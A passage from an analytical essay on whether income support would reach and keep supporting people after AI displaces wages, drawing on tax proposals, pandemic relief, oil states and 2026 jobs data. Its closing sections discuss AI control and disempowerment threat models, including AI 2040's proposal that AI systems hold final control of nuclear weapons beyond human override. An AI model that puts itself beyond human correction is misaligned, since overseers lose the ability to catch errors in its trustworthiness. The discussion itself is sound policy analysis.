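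Once a wealth fund is big enough, it can pay people without a large yearly tax, but somebody must first give it the assets. Unless companies hand over shares early, while the shares are cheap, the fund will grow slowly or the government will have to borrow to fill it. Altman's 2021 plan would fill the fund by taking 2.5% of large companies' value in shares every year, which makes the plan partly a tax on capital.

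Albrecht's main objection to taxing capital is that workers would end up paying. If savers insist on earning 4% after a 20% tax, firms have to pay them 5%, so firms buy fewer machines, only those that earn at least that much. With fewer machines, workers produce and earn less. An agreement among all countries would stop capital from moving abroad but would not stop savers from spending their money instead of investing it.

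This is a serious cost while most people still live on wages, and a reason not to impose a heavy tax early. It is a weaker objection to the argument from general prosperity, because people without wages can't lose them and would receive the revenue. A low rate would also be enough to meet basic needs in a much richer economy, whereas Trammell and Patel want high rates to stop inequality from growing without limit. Even in Anthropic's extreme scenario for 2030, the rate needed to pay every adult $1,000 a month would fall from 26% to about 13%, because both output and capital's share of it would be higher.

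Trammell and Patel note that a flat tax on consumption would not discourage saving in an economy that runs on capital alone. Anyone who spent less than the average, currently about $78,000 a year per adult, would get back more than they paid. Trammell and Patel don't want to rely on the tax because ownership would keep getting more concentrated, which affects who holds power. Someone concerned only with food and rent could reasonably prefer the tax.

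Dario Amodei suggested the 3% tax on AI sales in 2025. It has the weakest tax base, since AI sales would have to be more than three times the country's output to pay for the scheme. A tax on computing or chips would have the same problem until computing became a large part of the economy. It would also fall partly on foreigners. If a Kenyan company used an American AI system, its customers in Kenya would help pay a dividend to people in the United States.

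Musk's prediction of a universal high income depends most on growth. Paying every American adult $100,000 a year would cost $26.7 trillion, which no government could collect from an economy of about $31 trillion. If the economy grew tenfold at today's prices, the same payments would take about 9% of output, roughly the share that the $1,000-a-month scheme would take now. Musk's prediction is therefore about how rich the country will be, and a government would still need one of the other proposals to fund the payments.

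## Whether support would arrive before incomes fall

In the Astral Codex Ten thread, Scott Alexander concedes that people in the industries AI affects first "may have a very bad time" before the economy has grown enough to provide for everyone, and that they might be a very large group. He objects only to calling them a permanent underclass, because he thinks their suffering would be temporary.

Temporary hardship could last most of a working life, since output growing at 9% a year takes 53 years to rise a hundredfold. Alexander's advice to have savings ready doesn't help people who can't save. In a 2024 Federal Reserve survey, only 55% of American adults had set aside enough for three months of expenses. In most states, unemployment insurance lasts no more than 26 weeks.

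People would not have to wait for hundredfold growth if governments collected more than Alexander's 1% in the meantime. The share they would need to collect depends on how fast wages fall and output grows.

### Half of all wages lost in five years

Suppose output is 100, of which workers receive 60 in wages and owners of capital and land receive 40. If half the wages disappear within five years, workers lose 30. If output grows by 9% a year over that period, as in Anthropic's extreme scenario for 2030, it reaches 154, and replacing the lost wages in full takes about 19% of it. At an ordinary 2% a year, output reaches only 110, and replacing them takes about 27%.

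The government's existing revenue would change too. Suppose it taxes wages at 25% and other income at 15%, which at first raises 21, just enough to fund its existing services. The table assumes that those services still cost 21 after five years and that the new payments are untaxed.

| After five years | Output grows 9% a year | Output grows 2% a year |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of replacing all lost wages | 19.5% of output | 27% of output |
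| Cost of replacing a third of them | 6.5% of output | 9% of output |
| Revenue at the old tax rates | 26 | 20 |
| Tax on other income needed to replace a third (15% at first) | 19% | 29% |
| Tax on other income needed to replace all | 35% | 54% |

With fast growth, owners' income triples, and a small tax rise is enough to replace a third of the lost wages. With slow growth, revenue falls as the government needs more of it, and the tax rate on owners must almost double to replace the same share. In either case, someone who had earned $60,000 would receive $20,000, which might cover basic needs but not the mortgage they took out on their old salary.

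The timing of growth also matters. If half of all wages were gone after two years and output had grown by only 2% a year, replacing them in full would take 29% of output at that point, however fast the economy grew later. A government could borrow against the later growth if lenders also expected it and the government could tax it when it came.

### Early or late, gradual or sudden

Recent forecasts of human-level AI range from about 2029 to 2050 or later, and wages could fall within a few years of that or over decades. The speed determines who loses work. If careers last forty years, 2.5% of the workforce retires each year. If half of all jobs disappear over thirty years, 1.7% of the original number go each year. Employers then never have to dismiss anyone, but they fill only a third of the jobs that retiring workers leave, so two out of three young people can't find one. If half disappear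 in five years, retirement accounts for only a quarter of the losses, and even employers who hired nobody would have to dismiss more than a third of their original staff.

The speed of AI's progress also affects how many jobs disappear. In *AI and the Two Margins of Work*, Esposito and Zhang (2026) modelled an economy in which AI takes over tasks in existing firms but also makes it easier to launch new products. In their simulation, a sudden gain in AI's efficiency immediately cuts paid hours by 4.6%. The same gain spread over seven years cuts them by only about 0.25%, because firms have time to expand and new products need workers.

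Their historical evidence shows how slow that process is. American firms founded before 1978 employed 5.7 million fewer people in 1998 than in 1978, while firms founded from 1978 onwards came to employ 45.7 million, or 42% of the total. The model is built on the assumption that new products will keep needing human workers, so it is little guide to an economy in which machines can do everything. Both authors work for micro1, a company that recruits people to train AI systems and has a business interest in a reassuring result.

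| | Wages fall over about thirty years | Wages fall within five years |
|---|---|---|
| Starting before 2030 | Many young people never get a job; governments can adapt existing schemes, but may see no emergency | Households have had no time to save; governments have neither the taxes nor a payment scheme ready |
| Starting after 2045 | Easiest for both, if governments use the time | Mass dismissals, but households and governments have had twenty years to prepare |

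An early, sudden fall in incomes is hardest on households and governments, especially if output grows slowly at first. A software explosion lasting only a year and a half would end before most legislatures had agreed on a new tax.

Extra time helps only to a limited extent. A public fund that received 1% of output every year and grew with the economy would hold 20% of a year's output after twenty years. At 2% growth, that would replace a third of the lost wages for about two years. The fund could therefore support people while a government set up new taxes, but it couldn't replace those taxes. Governments might also do nothing for twenty years because nobody yet needed the money.

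### Wages in Britain's industrial revolution

The best-known example of wages lagging behind output is Britain between about 1780 and 1840. The historian Robert Allen named the period after Friedrich Engels, who described the misery of English workers in 1845. Allen (2009), in *Engels' pause*, reported that output per worker rose by 46% over those sixty years, while the real wage (what pay could buy) rose by 12%. The real wage did not rise at all from 1800 to 1830, as the famous inventions of the Industrial Revolution spread. But between 1840 and 1900, output per worker rose by 90% and the real wage by 123%.

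In Allen's model, new technology raised the demand for capital, which doubled the rate of profit. Owners invested part of their profits in more factories and machines. Once there was enough capital to match the technology, wages rose with productivity. Low wages therefore helped pay for later prosperity, but most of the workers who earned them did not benefit. Stevenson points out in *What Is There to Fear in a Post AGI World* that a typical person born when the new technology was taking off had stopped working before people like them gained from it.

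Other historians dispute the figures. Crafts (2020), in *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution*, compares the main estimates.

| Rise between 1780 and 1840 | |
|---|---|
| Output per worker, Allen's figure | 46% |
| Output per worker, newer estimate | 38% |
| Real wage, Charles Feinstein's estimate, which Allen cites | 12% |
| Real wage, Jane Humphries and Jacob Weisdorf | 35% |
| Real wage, Gregory Clark | 46.5% |

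Clark's wage estimates show no pause. Crafts sees no good reason to prefer the two higher wage estimates, but he still disputes Allen's account of who gained. He argues that calculating labour's share of national income requires adjusting wages for the prices of everything Britain produced, not just what workers bought. These prices moved differently because exports such as cotton cloth became much cheaper. By his calculation, labour's share rose slightly, from 56% in 1800 to 60% in 1860, whereas Allen calculated that it fell to 44%. Profits grew mainly at the expense of landowners' rents.

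Crafts is probably right about the shares, but a family's survival depends on the price of bread and lodging, so the cost of living is the better measure for the third premise. Even in his table, what a worker's pay could buy rose by less than 12% in the fifty years to 1820. He attributes this to slow productivity growth, under 0.4% a year before 1830, and to rapid population growth, which in earlier centuries would have pushed wages down by about a quarter.

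Averages also hide what happened to particular trades. Spinning machines made yarn cheap, which at first raised handloom weavers' pay from 75 pence a week in 1770 to 276 in 1805. The power loom then brought it back down to 75 by 1830. The number of handloom weavers fell from about 240,000 in 1820 to 43,000 in 1850. Farm labourers who had lost their winter earnings to threshing machines rioted from 1830 to 1832. In 1834, Parliament responded to the rising cost of poor relief by making it harder for people fit for work to get any. The weavers' losses are barely visible in labour's share of income, so a government that watched only that figure would have missed them.

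This period is a limited guide to AI, which could spread much faster than steam did and create less new work. According to Crafts, steam added only about 0.02 percentage points a year to productivity growth between 1800 and 1830, and even in 1851 textiles, metals and machine-making employed just 13% of workers. New kinds of work also appeared, and the share of families in lower-middle-class occupations rose from 8.6% in 1798 to 15.4% in 1846.

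A faster change could also be over sooner. At 9% growth a year, output rises by 46% in less than four and a half years, rather than the sixty it took in Britain. But the average wage in Britain stagnated, whereas half of all wages disappear in the example above, and few tenants could go four years without paying rent.

### How fast governments paid in 2020 and 2021

The pandemic showed how quickly a rich country can replace lost income. The American president declared a national emergency on 13 March 2020 and signed a relief law on 27 March. Money was reaching bank accounts by mid-April, and by early June the government had sent 159 million payments worth $267 billion. Most adults got $1,200, then another $600 from the end of December and $1,400 from March 2021. The last round started within days of the law that authorised it, because the tax agency already had the bank details and the software.

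Those three payments came to $3,200, or about three weeks' pay for a typical full-time worker. People who had lost their jobs depended far more on unemployment benefits, to which Congress added $600 a week until the end of July 2020. Congress chose a flat sum because many state computer systems were too old to work out a percentage of each person's former pay. The economists Peter Ganong, Pascal Noel and Joseph Vavra calculated that about three quarters of eligible workers could receive more in benefits than they had earned at work, but many waited weeks or months for their first payment.

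Government payments reduced poverty even though unemployment reached nearly 15% in April 2020. The share of Americans in poverty, counting taxes and benefits, fell from about 12% in 2019 to 9% in 2020. This is the strongest evidence that support can arrive in time.

In March 2021, Congress raised the child tax credit from at most $2,000 a year per child to $3,600 for children under six and $3,000 for older ones. For the first time, parents with little or no income could claim the full amount. The government paid half of it in monthly instalments. The first went out on 15 July, four months after the law passed, and covered about 60 million children. Child poverty fell from 9.7% in 2020 to 5.2% in 2021, the lowest on record. The Census Bureau estimated that the credit kept 2.9 million children out of poverty that year, and the $1,400 payments helped too.

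The larger credit was for one year, and Congress did not renew it. Researchers at Columbia University estimated that the monthly child poverty rate rose from 12.1% in December 2021 to 17% in January 2022, after the monthly payments stopped. That is about 3.7 million more children in poverty. The annual rate for 2022 was 12.4%, more than double the 2021 rate.

The poorest Americans were the easiest to miss, because people with very low incomes need not file a tax return and the agency had no details for them. An Urban Institute survey in May 2020 found that about 59% of adults in poor families had received the first payment, compared with roughly 70% of all adults. In September the agency wrote to about nine million people who might not have claimed theirs. The first law also excluded many families in which one spouse was an immigrant without a Social Security number, and it paid nothing for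 dependants over 16, including most students whose parents supported them.

Poorer countries could afford much less. The International Monetary Fund put extra spending and tax relief up to late 2021 at about 12% of output in advanced economies, 6% in emerging ones and 3% in low-income countries. The World Bank estimated that the number of people in extreme poverty rose by about 70 million in 2020. Lack of money was a bigger obstacle than lack of technology. In April 2020 Togo, one of the world's poorest countries, launched a scheme that registered and paid informal workers by mobile phone, often within minutes. It reached about half a million people in its first months, but paid them only around $20 a month.

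The United States borrowed most of what it paid out, and lenders could expect people to go back to work and pay taxes again. Lenders could not expect that after a lasting collapse of wages. The payments also put more money into an economy that was producing less. Economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco estimated that American support measures may have added about three percentage points to inflation by the end of 2021. Payments during an AI boom should raise prices less if the supply of goods is growing, though this would not apply to rents in crowded cities.

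In dw2's *Disbelieve?* (2024), the futurist David Wood argues that governments should start supporting people whom automation has already left behind, because the turmoil of sudden mass job loss would make it harder to agree on a new social contract. The pandemic is partly evidence against this, since Congress acted in two weeks because so many people lost their income at once. But Congress relied on existing tax records and benefit offices, and lawmakers didn't have to agree on who would pay.

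### Employment in late 2026

American employment figures show no general collapse in jobs. Employers cut 6,000 jobs in November 2026, but unemployment fell to 4%, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. loses jobs, but unemployment falls to 4%* (2026). Unemployment fell partly because 178,000 people left the workforce. The economy needs few new jobs to keep the rate steady because of retirements and the immigration crackdown. Hourly pay rose 3% in a year, the smallest gain in almost six years.

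Employers are dismissing very few people. New claims for unemployment benefits are at their lowest in more than 57 years, but young Americans have been almost entirely shut out of the labour market, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *US economy unexpectedly shed jobs in November; unemployment rate falls to 4%* (2026). "The AI Jobspocalypse this is not," the economist Bill Adams said in Missoula Current's *Job gains shrivel in November as people flee labor market* (2026), though he thinks AI is holding back hiring in some industries while creating jobs in others.

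The most detailed evidence on young workers comes from the payroll company ADP. *No Widespread Displacement* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses its records to compare people aged 22 to 25 in occupations more and less exposed to AI. Between the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 and June 2026, employment fell by about 11% in the more exposed occupations and grew by about 10% in the others. Employment in the more exposed occupations was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the others (0.89/1.10 = 0.81), up from 15% a year earlier. Experienced workers show no comparable gap. Employers mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing them, and the losses were concentrated in work that AI tends to automate rather than assist.

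Brynjolfsson and his co-authors don't claim to have shown that AI is the cause. The gap shrinks when they account for education, some of the trends began before many people used generative AI, and the gap is larger in ADP's records than in national surveys. In OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026), the Harvard economist David Deming says that junior hiring began to fall about six months before ChatGPT came out, and he suspects remote work. Brynjolfsson's group still finds a gap after allowing for remote work. But *Will AI Replace Juniors?* (Rost and Stephany, 2026) reports that Robert Fairlie and Wu found no significant relative rise in unemployment among recent American graduates. The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* points out that unemployment has also risen among young people who didn't go to college, who are less likely to work in exposed occupations.

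These results may be compatible. A graduate who would have become a programmer but takes a warehouse job widens the gap between occupations without adding to unemployment. Some of the 19% may therefore reflect people entering other occupations, which is a loss if the new job pays less, but not destitution.

Employers expect the trend to continue. Rost and Stephany surveyed managers at 1,435 German firms in mid-2026. The managers expected AI to reduce their hiring over the next two years, more for beginners than for experienced staff. They were less willing to use AI in place of a new recruit when the work required judgement. The survey recorded intentions, and German studies of actual employment have not found a clear effect so far.

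If AI is behind the weak hiring of young people, the change so far looks like the gradual kind, in which beginners bear most of the loss. American income support is badly designed for them. Someone who has never had a job usually can't claim unemployment insurance, and an emergency scheme triggered by rising unemployment would not have started with the rate at 4%.

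## Whether the share would last

A payment that arrives in time can still stop or shrink. Alaska's governor halved the state's oil dividend with a veto in 2016, and Congress let an expansion of the child tax credit expire after a year. Iran's government cut energy subsidies in late 2010 and began paying cash to almost every resident. The payment was at first worth more than a quarter of a typical household's income, but the government left the amount unchanged while prices rose, and within five years it had lost more than half its value. People with jobs can usually get through such a loss, but people without wages need the payment to continue and keep its value.

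### What keeps governments paying

Rudolf Laine, who writes about AI, argued in a 2024 essay, *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI*, that ordinary people would lose the means to make governments keep up such payments.

1. Since the Industrial Revolution, states have grown stronger by educating their people and letting them prosper, because they need skilled workers and customers.
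2. People can also refuse to cooperate. A government has to listen if a vital industry strikes or part of the army threatens a coup.
3. Machines that do all the work and the fighting remove both reasons to care what people want.
4. States go on competing, and those that spend less on people and more on machines gain an advantage.
5. Payments then depend on the goodwill of whoever controls the machines.

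The historical evidence for the early steps is good, especially on war. Kenneth Scheve and David Stasavage found in *Taxing the Rich* (2016) that countries that raised mass armies in the First World War increased their top tax rates far more than countries that did not. Laine relies on Walter Scheidel's *The Great Leveler* (2017), which attributes the largest falls in inequality to war, revolution, state collapse and plague. But a government can meet basic needs without reducing inequality much, so Scheidel's record is weaker evidence about the fourth premise than about how equal the future would be.

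Pensioners are the best counterexample to the last step. Public pensions cost rich countries about 8% of output on average, although the recipients no longer work and can't strike. But pensioners vote, they paid into the system for decades, and the workers who now fund their pensions expect to grow old too. People who had never had a job could not appeal to either of the last two facts.

Competition between states threatens a small share less than a large one. Suppose two countries each invest half their output and grow by 30% a year, and one of them moves 1% of output from investment to payments. If growth is proportional to investment, its growth falls to 29.4%, and after ten years its economy is 4.5% smaller than its rival's. Moving 10% of output would leave it 38% smaller. A government could therefore afford Scott Alexander's 1% for a long time, but would face pressure to cut a more generous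 scheme, particularly in a war.

Laine and Luke Drago extended the argument to companies in *The Intelligence Curse* (2025). They expect firms to stop hiring beginners and then automate one level of staff after another until only a few executives remain. Governments would collect their revenue from AI companies instead of workers and would have less reason to invest in people, as has happened in some oil-rich countries. Drago and Laine think people can avoid this by guarding against AI disasters without concentrating control of AI, spreading tools that keep ordinary people useful, and strengthening democratic institutions before people lose their bargaining power.

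Jan Kulveit and colleagues argued in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that people could lose their influence even if nobody set out to take it.

1. Economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well at present, but nothing guarantees this.
2. People influence them through deliberate choices, such as voting and shopping, and also because none of them can run without human work and thought.
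3. As AI replaces that work and thought, both kinds of influence weaken.
4. Where firms or governments already profit from harming people, AI helps them do it more effectively.
5. A loss of influence in one area spreads to others, as when rich companies obtain laws that make them richer.
6. In the end, people may be unable to command enough resources even to stay alive.

The influence that comes from being needed is easy to overlook because people rarely have to use it. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners tried to seize power in Moscow, and the coup collapsed within three days, partly because elite troops would not storm the Russian parliament building, as machines that followed orders would have done. The third step is less certain for voting, because a vote counts the same whether or not the voter is useful. Kulveit and colleagues would answer that votes matter only if officials carry out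 the result, and that voters would increasingly depend on AI for what they know about politics. This is plausible, but they can't say how quickly people would lose influence, and a slow loss would give voters time to respond.

### States that live from oil

A government with enough oil can fund itself without much of its people's labour, so oil states are the closest thing to a test of whether the share would last.

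| Country | Government when the oil money came | What people got |
|---|---|---|
| Norway | Parliamentary democracy since the 1880s | Public health care, schooling and pensions, partly from oil money |
| Kuwait | Ruling family | Free health care and schooling, and government jobs, for the third of residents who are citizens |
| Oman | Absolute ruler facing a rebellion | Hardly any schools or roads until a coup in 1970, then very rapid improvement |
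| Nigeria | Mostly military rule until 1999 | The share living on less than $1 a day rose from 36% in 1970 to almost 70% in 2000 |
| Equatorial Guinea | Dictatorship | About three quarters were below the national poverty line in 2006, when output per person was among the highest in Africa |

Nigeria is a weaker test than people often assume. Xavier Sala-i-Martin and Arvind Subramanian, who calculated the Nigerian poverty figures, put the country's oil revenue from 1965 to 2000 at about $350 billion. That is only around $120 a year for each Nigerian, too little to support anyone. Equatorial Guinea is the clearest example of the danger Laine describes. It had plenty of oil and fewer than about a million people, yet its rulers left most of them poor.

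Norway is encouraging, but its oil fund pays for only roughly a quarter of the government's budget, and most of the rest comes from taxes that depend on people working. The Gulf monarchies, Moravec's example, come closer to a state that doesn't need its citizens' labour. They levy no income tax on wages, yet they have looked after their citizens for decades.

Fear of unrest is probably part of the reason Gulf rulers share their oil wealth. In January 2011, days after protesters drove out Tunisia's president, Kuwait's emir announced a gift of 1,000 dinars (about $3,600) to every citizen and free basic food for more than a year. Over the next two months, Saudi Arabia promised its people about $130 billion in new spending. In the 1970s, Oman's new sultan built schools and hospitals while fighting a rebellion. Rulers with automated police and soldiers would have less to fear from unrest. People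 can also lose a share that depends on citizenship if the government takes their citizenship away. Since 2024 Kuwait has revoked the nationality of tens of thousands of people, many of them women who had gained it by marriage. The government said that many could keep their benefits, but they now depend on the government keeping its word.

Researchers disagree about how much oil itself makes governments less accountable. Michael Ross compared 113 countries in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001) and found that those dependent on oil exports were less democratic than others with similar incomes. He proposed that oil money lets rulers keep taxes low, buy support and fund strong security forces, and that it makes a country rich without the schooling and specialised jobs that help people organise. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo (2011) compared countries with their own past, in some cases back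 to 1800, and did not find that oil made them less democratic. Jørgen Andersen and Ross (2014) replied that the harm appears only after the 1970s, when governments took over the industry from foreign companies and began to keep most of the profit.

The reply is convincing, because oil can't free a government from depending on its taxpayers while foreigners take most of the money. Luis Martínez's study of Colombian municipalities also supports it. He found that extra revenue from property tax improved public services more than extra oil royalties did. There is also stronger evidence that oil helps autocrats stay in power than that it turns established democracies into autocracies, which is reassuring for Norwegians and, to a lesser degree, for Americans. But according to the figure in Laine's essay, only about 13% of the world's people live in liberal democracies.

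### Shares and automated force

People who doubt that governments will keep paying often conclude that they should own shares. The programmer Fernando Borretti argues in *No-One Escapes the Permanent Underclass* that shares would not protect them either. He imagines an economy in which machines do all the work and the state enforces property rights, so the owners contribute nothing that the machines or the state need. When a war comes, the government wants the owners' factories, and the owners have no army and no skills to withhold. Officials take the factories by changing the names in a database, and the machines keep working.

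Expropriation damages the economy today largely because managers leave, investors stop investing and workers put in less effort, so governments that respect property tend to do better. Borretti argues that obedient machines would work just as hard for the new owner. That would remove one protection against expropriation, but not the only one. In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman seized most of the American steel industry to prevent a strike. The Supreme Court ruled the seizure illegal in June, and he returned the mills, after which the steelworkers struck for 53 days. The court had no troops to enforce its ruling, but Truman obeyed because he accepted its authority and needed others to accept his. Neither reason depends on whether people or machines make the steel, but the second might weaken if machines also replaced soldiers and civil servants.

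A democratic government that seized the shares could pay the profits out to everyone, including people without wages, and those who had owned nothing would gain. In Borretti's story, the seizure therefore threatens people's basic needs mainly because nobody might be able to hold the government to account afterwards. He thinks even the officials would eventually lose control, because people are slow and have to sleep. Countries that left military decisions to machines would defeat those that did not, until the human leaders were merely ceremonial. His argument assumes constant, serious conflict between states, and it would be weaker if states agreed to keep people in charge of weapons.

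### Votes, legal claims and the price of a small share

In Astral Codex Ten, Alexander replies to Laine that governments will have many chances to step in before machines take over the economy, and could require AI systems to obey the state rather than the companies that built them. Power might also stay divided among so many companies and institutions that no group could overthrow the state. Democratic rules would then still apply, and Alexander thinks voters who now reject wealth taxes might change their minds once the rich were idle and immortal. A tax that kept the return on wealth two percentage points below the economy's growth rate would halve the share held by an old fortune about every 35 years.

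This reply is hard to reconcile with Borretti's argument, because a government would need AI that obeys it over the AI's makers in order to seize everything. *How to Make the Future Better* warns that even democracies could become autocratic once they no longer need human labour for their economies or armies, and suggests developing AGI through a multilateral project so that no single country dominates. Requiring AI systems to obey lawful orders, with courts able to block unlawful ones, would be safer than having them obey whoever holds office.

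Legal claims have sometimes survived upheaval, but how much value they kept has depended on the kind of claim. West Germany's currency reform of 1948 turned 100 Reichsmarks of savings into 6.5 Deutschmarks, while people who owned shares or buildings kept most of what they had. A 1952 law then taxed the surviving wealth, at up to half its 1948 value over thirty years, to compensate people who had lost theirs. In Russia after 1917, the new government cancelled the old state's bonds and took the factories without compensation. Property lasted in West Germany, where the new rulers wanted private owners, and nobody can be sure that whoever controls advanced AI would want them.

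The remaining reply is that a small share would cost the powerful very little. Laine largely accepts this. He fears a frozen society in which people can no longer rise by their own efforts, but he writes in his essay that with strong enough AI, a lack of material comfort is not the problem. One reader of the essay replied that this concedes much of the claim that money won't matter after AGI, since people who say so usually mean comfort rather than influence. Astral Codex Ten also describes rule by a few oligarchs as a "tiny shoreline" between extinction and plenty for all, but does not estimate its size.

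The low cost of a share makes lasting support more likely but doesn't guarantee it. Equatorial Guinea's rulers could have paid for clinics and schools with money they would hardly have missed. If many people control large fortunes, a few generous ones could feed everyone, even if the rest are not generous. But if one ruler controls everything, the poor depend on the character of that ruler and of the successor.

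### The dispute over AI 2040

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, written by a team led by Thomas Larsen and published in July 2026, describes a future in which support does last. It presents its proposal, Plan A, as a recommendation rather than a prediction. Under the plan, the United States and China agree to monitor each other's AI chips, and the world delays superintelligence until 2040. Output still roughly doubles every year, and by the mid-2030s only 8% of Americans do paid work, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*.

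Americans in the scenario live on a citizen's dividend. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) reports that it starts at $25,000 a person in 2033 and reaches $1.6 million in 2035, after adjustment for sharply falling prices. It rises this fast because the government ties it to the supply of computing power. Unlike fixing the sum, as Iran did, this is a sensible way to keep a payment from falling behind as the economy grows. But the dividend would fall if computing power became scarce, so a minimum based on the price of food and housing would be safer.

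In the scenario's epilogue, people receive claims to resources in space and may sell them. Those who were rich before AGI buy up other people's galaxies, and the resulting inequality is permanent, although everyone is rich by the standards of 2026. One critic objects that the inequality is permanent only because whoever writes the rules chooses to let people trade their claims for assets on Earth. The critic would forbid sales, as American law already forbids people to sign away their Social Security benefits, or would leave most of space unallocated so that later generations could get a share. The supplement on space considers milder versions, including making people wait before they can sell and releasing 10% of resources now, 10% in a century and 10% in a millennium.

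The critic cites Russia's privatisation in the 1990s as a precedent. The government gave citizens vouchers for shares in state companies, many people sold theirs for a few dollars, and within a decade a small group controlled much of the economy. In a discussion of *AI 2040*, another reader doubted that this could happen with galaxies, because there would not be enough money on Earth to buy out more than a small minority. But a shortage of buyers lowers the price without preventing sales, as happened with the vouchers. The better reason to expect a different result is that someone with a dividend of $1.6 million would not need cash for food, as Russians did in 1992.

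Whether people can sell their claim on future output matters most for basic needs in the years before such a dividend exists. People who had lost their wages and spent their savings would be the first to sell, and would get the least for it. A monthly income that nobody can sell, pledge or borrow against would protect them from that, though a government could still repeal it.

### Control of the machines

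Every version of the promise, from a public fund to a charitable billionaire, assumes that people, or institutions acting for them, still control the machines. Zvi lists this among the unstated assumptions of Trammell and Patel's essay on inequality: people must remain the main holders of capital, be able to make sensible decisions about it when machines think far better than they do, and have their property respected indefinitely. *On Owning Galaxies* argues that it is a failure of imagination to believe AI shares will one day buy moons and galaxies. A reply to the post defends the survival of property as one of several possibilities, but agrees that nobody gets anything if the AI does not pursue the goals people intended.

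Good set the same condition in 1965, that the machine be "docile enough" to help people control it. The argument from general prosperity requires docility, but docility doesn't determine whom the machine obeys. An AI system could follow its owner's instructions perfectly while that owner cut off everyone else's share. In the process that Kulveit and colleagues describe, each system might do what its user asked while people as a whole lost influence.

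*AI 2040* tries to deal with both dangers by dividing the work of government between AI systems and people. Once researchers are very certain that the systems are trustworthy, the systems take final control of nuclear weapons and would refuse to take part in a coup, while elected leaders and other rulers keep making everyday policy. This would help stop a president from seizing power or a general from taking the money meant for a dividend. It would also leave people with no way to overrule the systems if the researchers were wrong, so the plan sets aside most of a decade to check the systems first.
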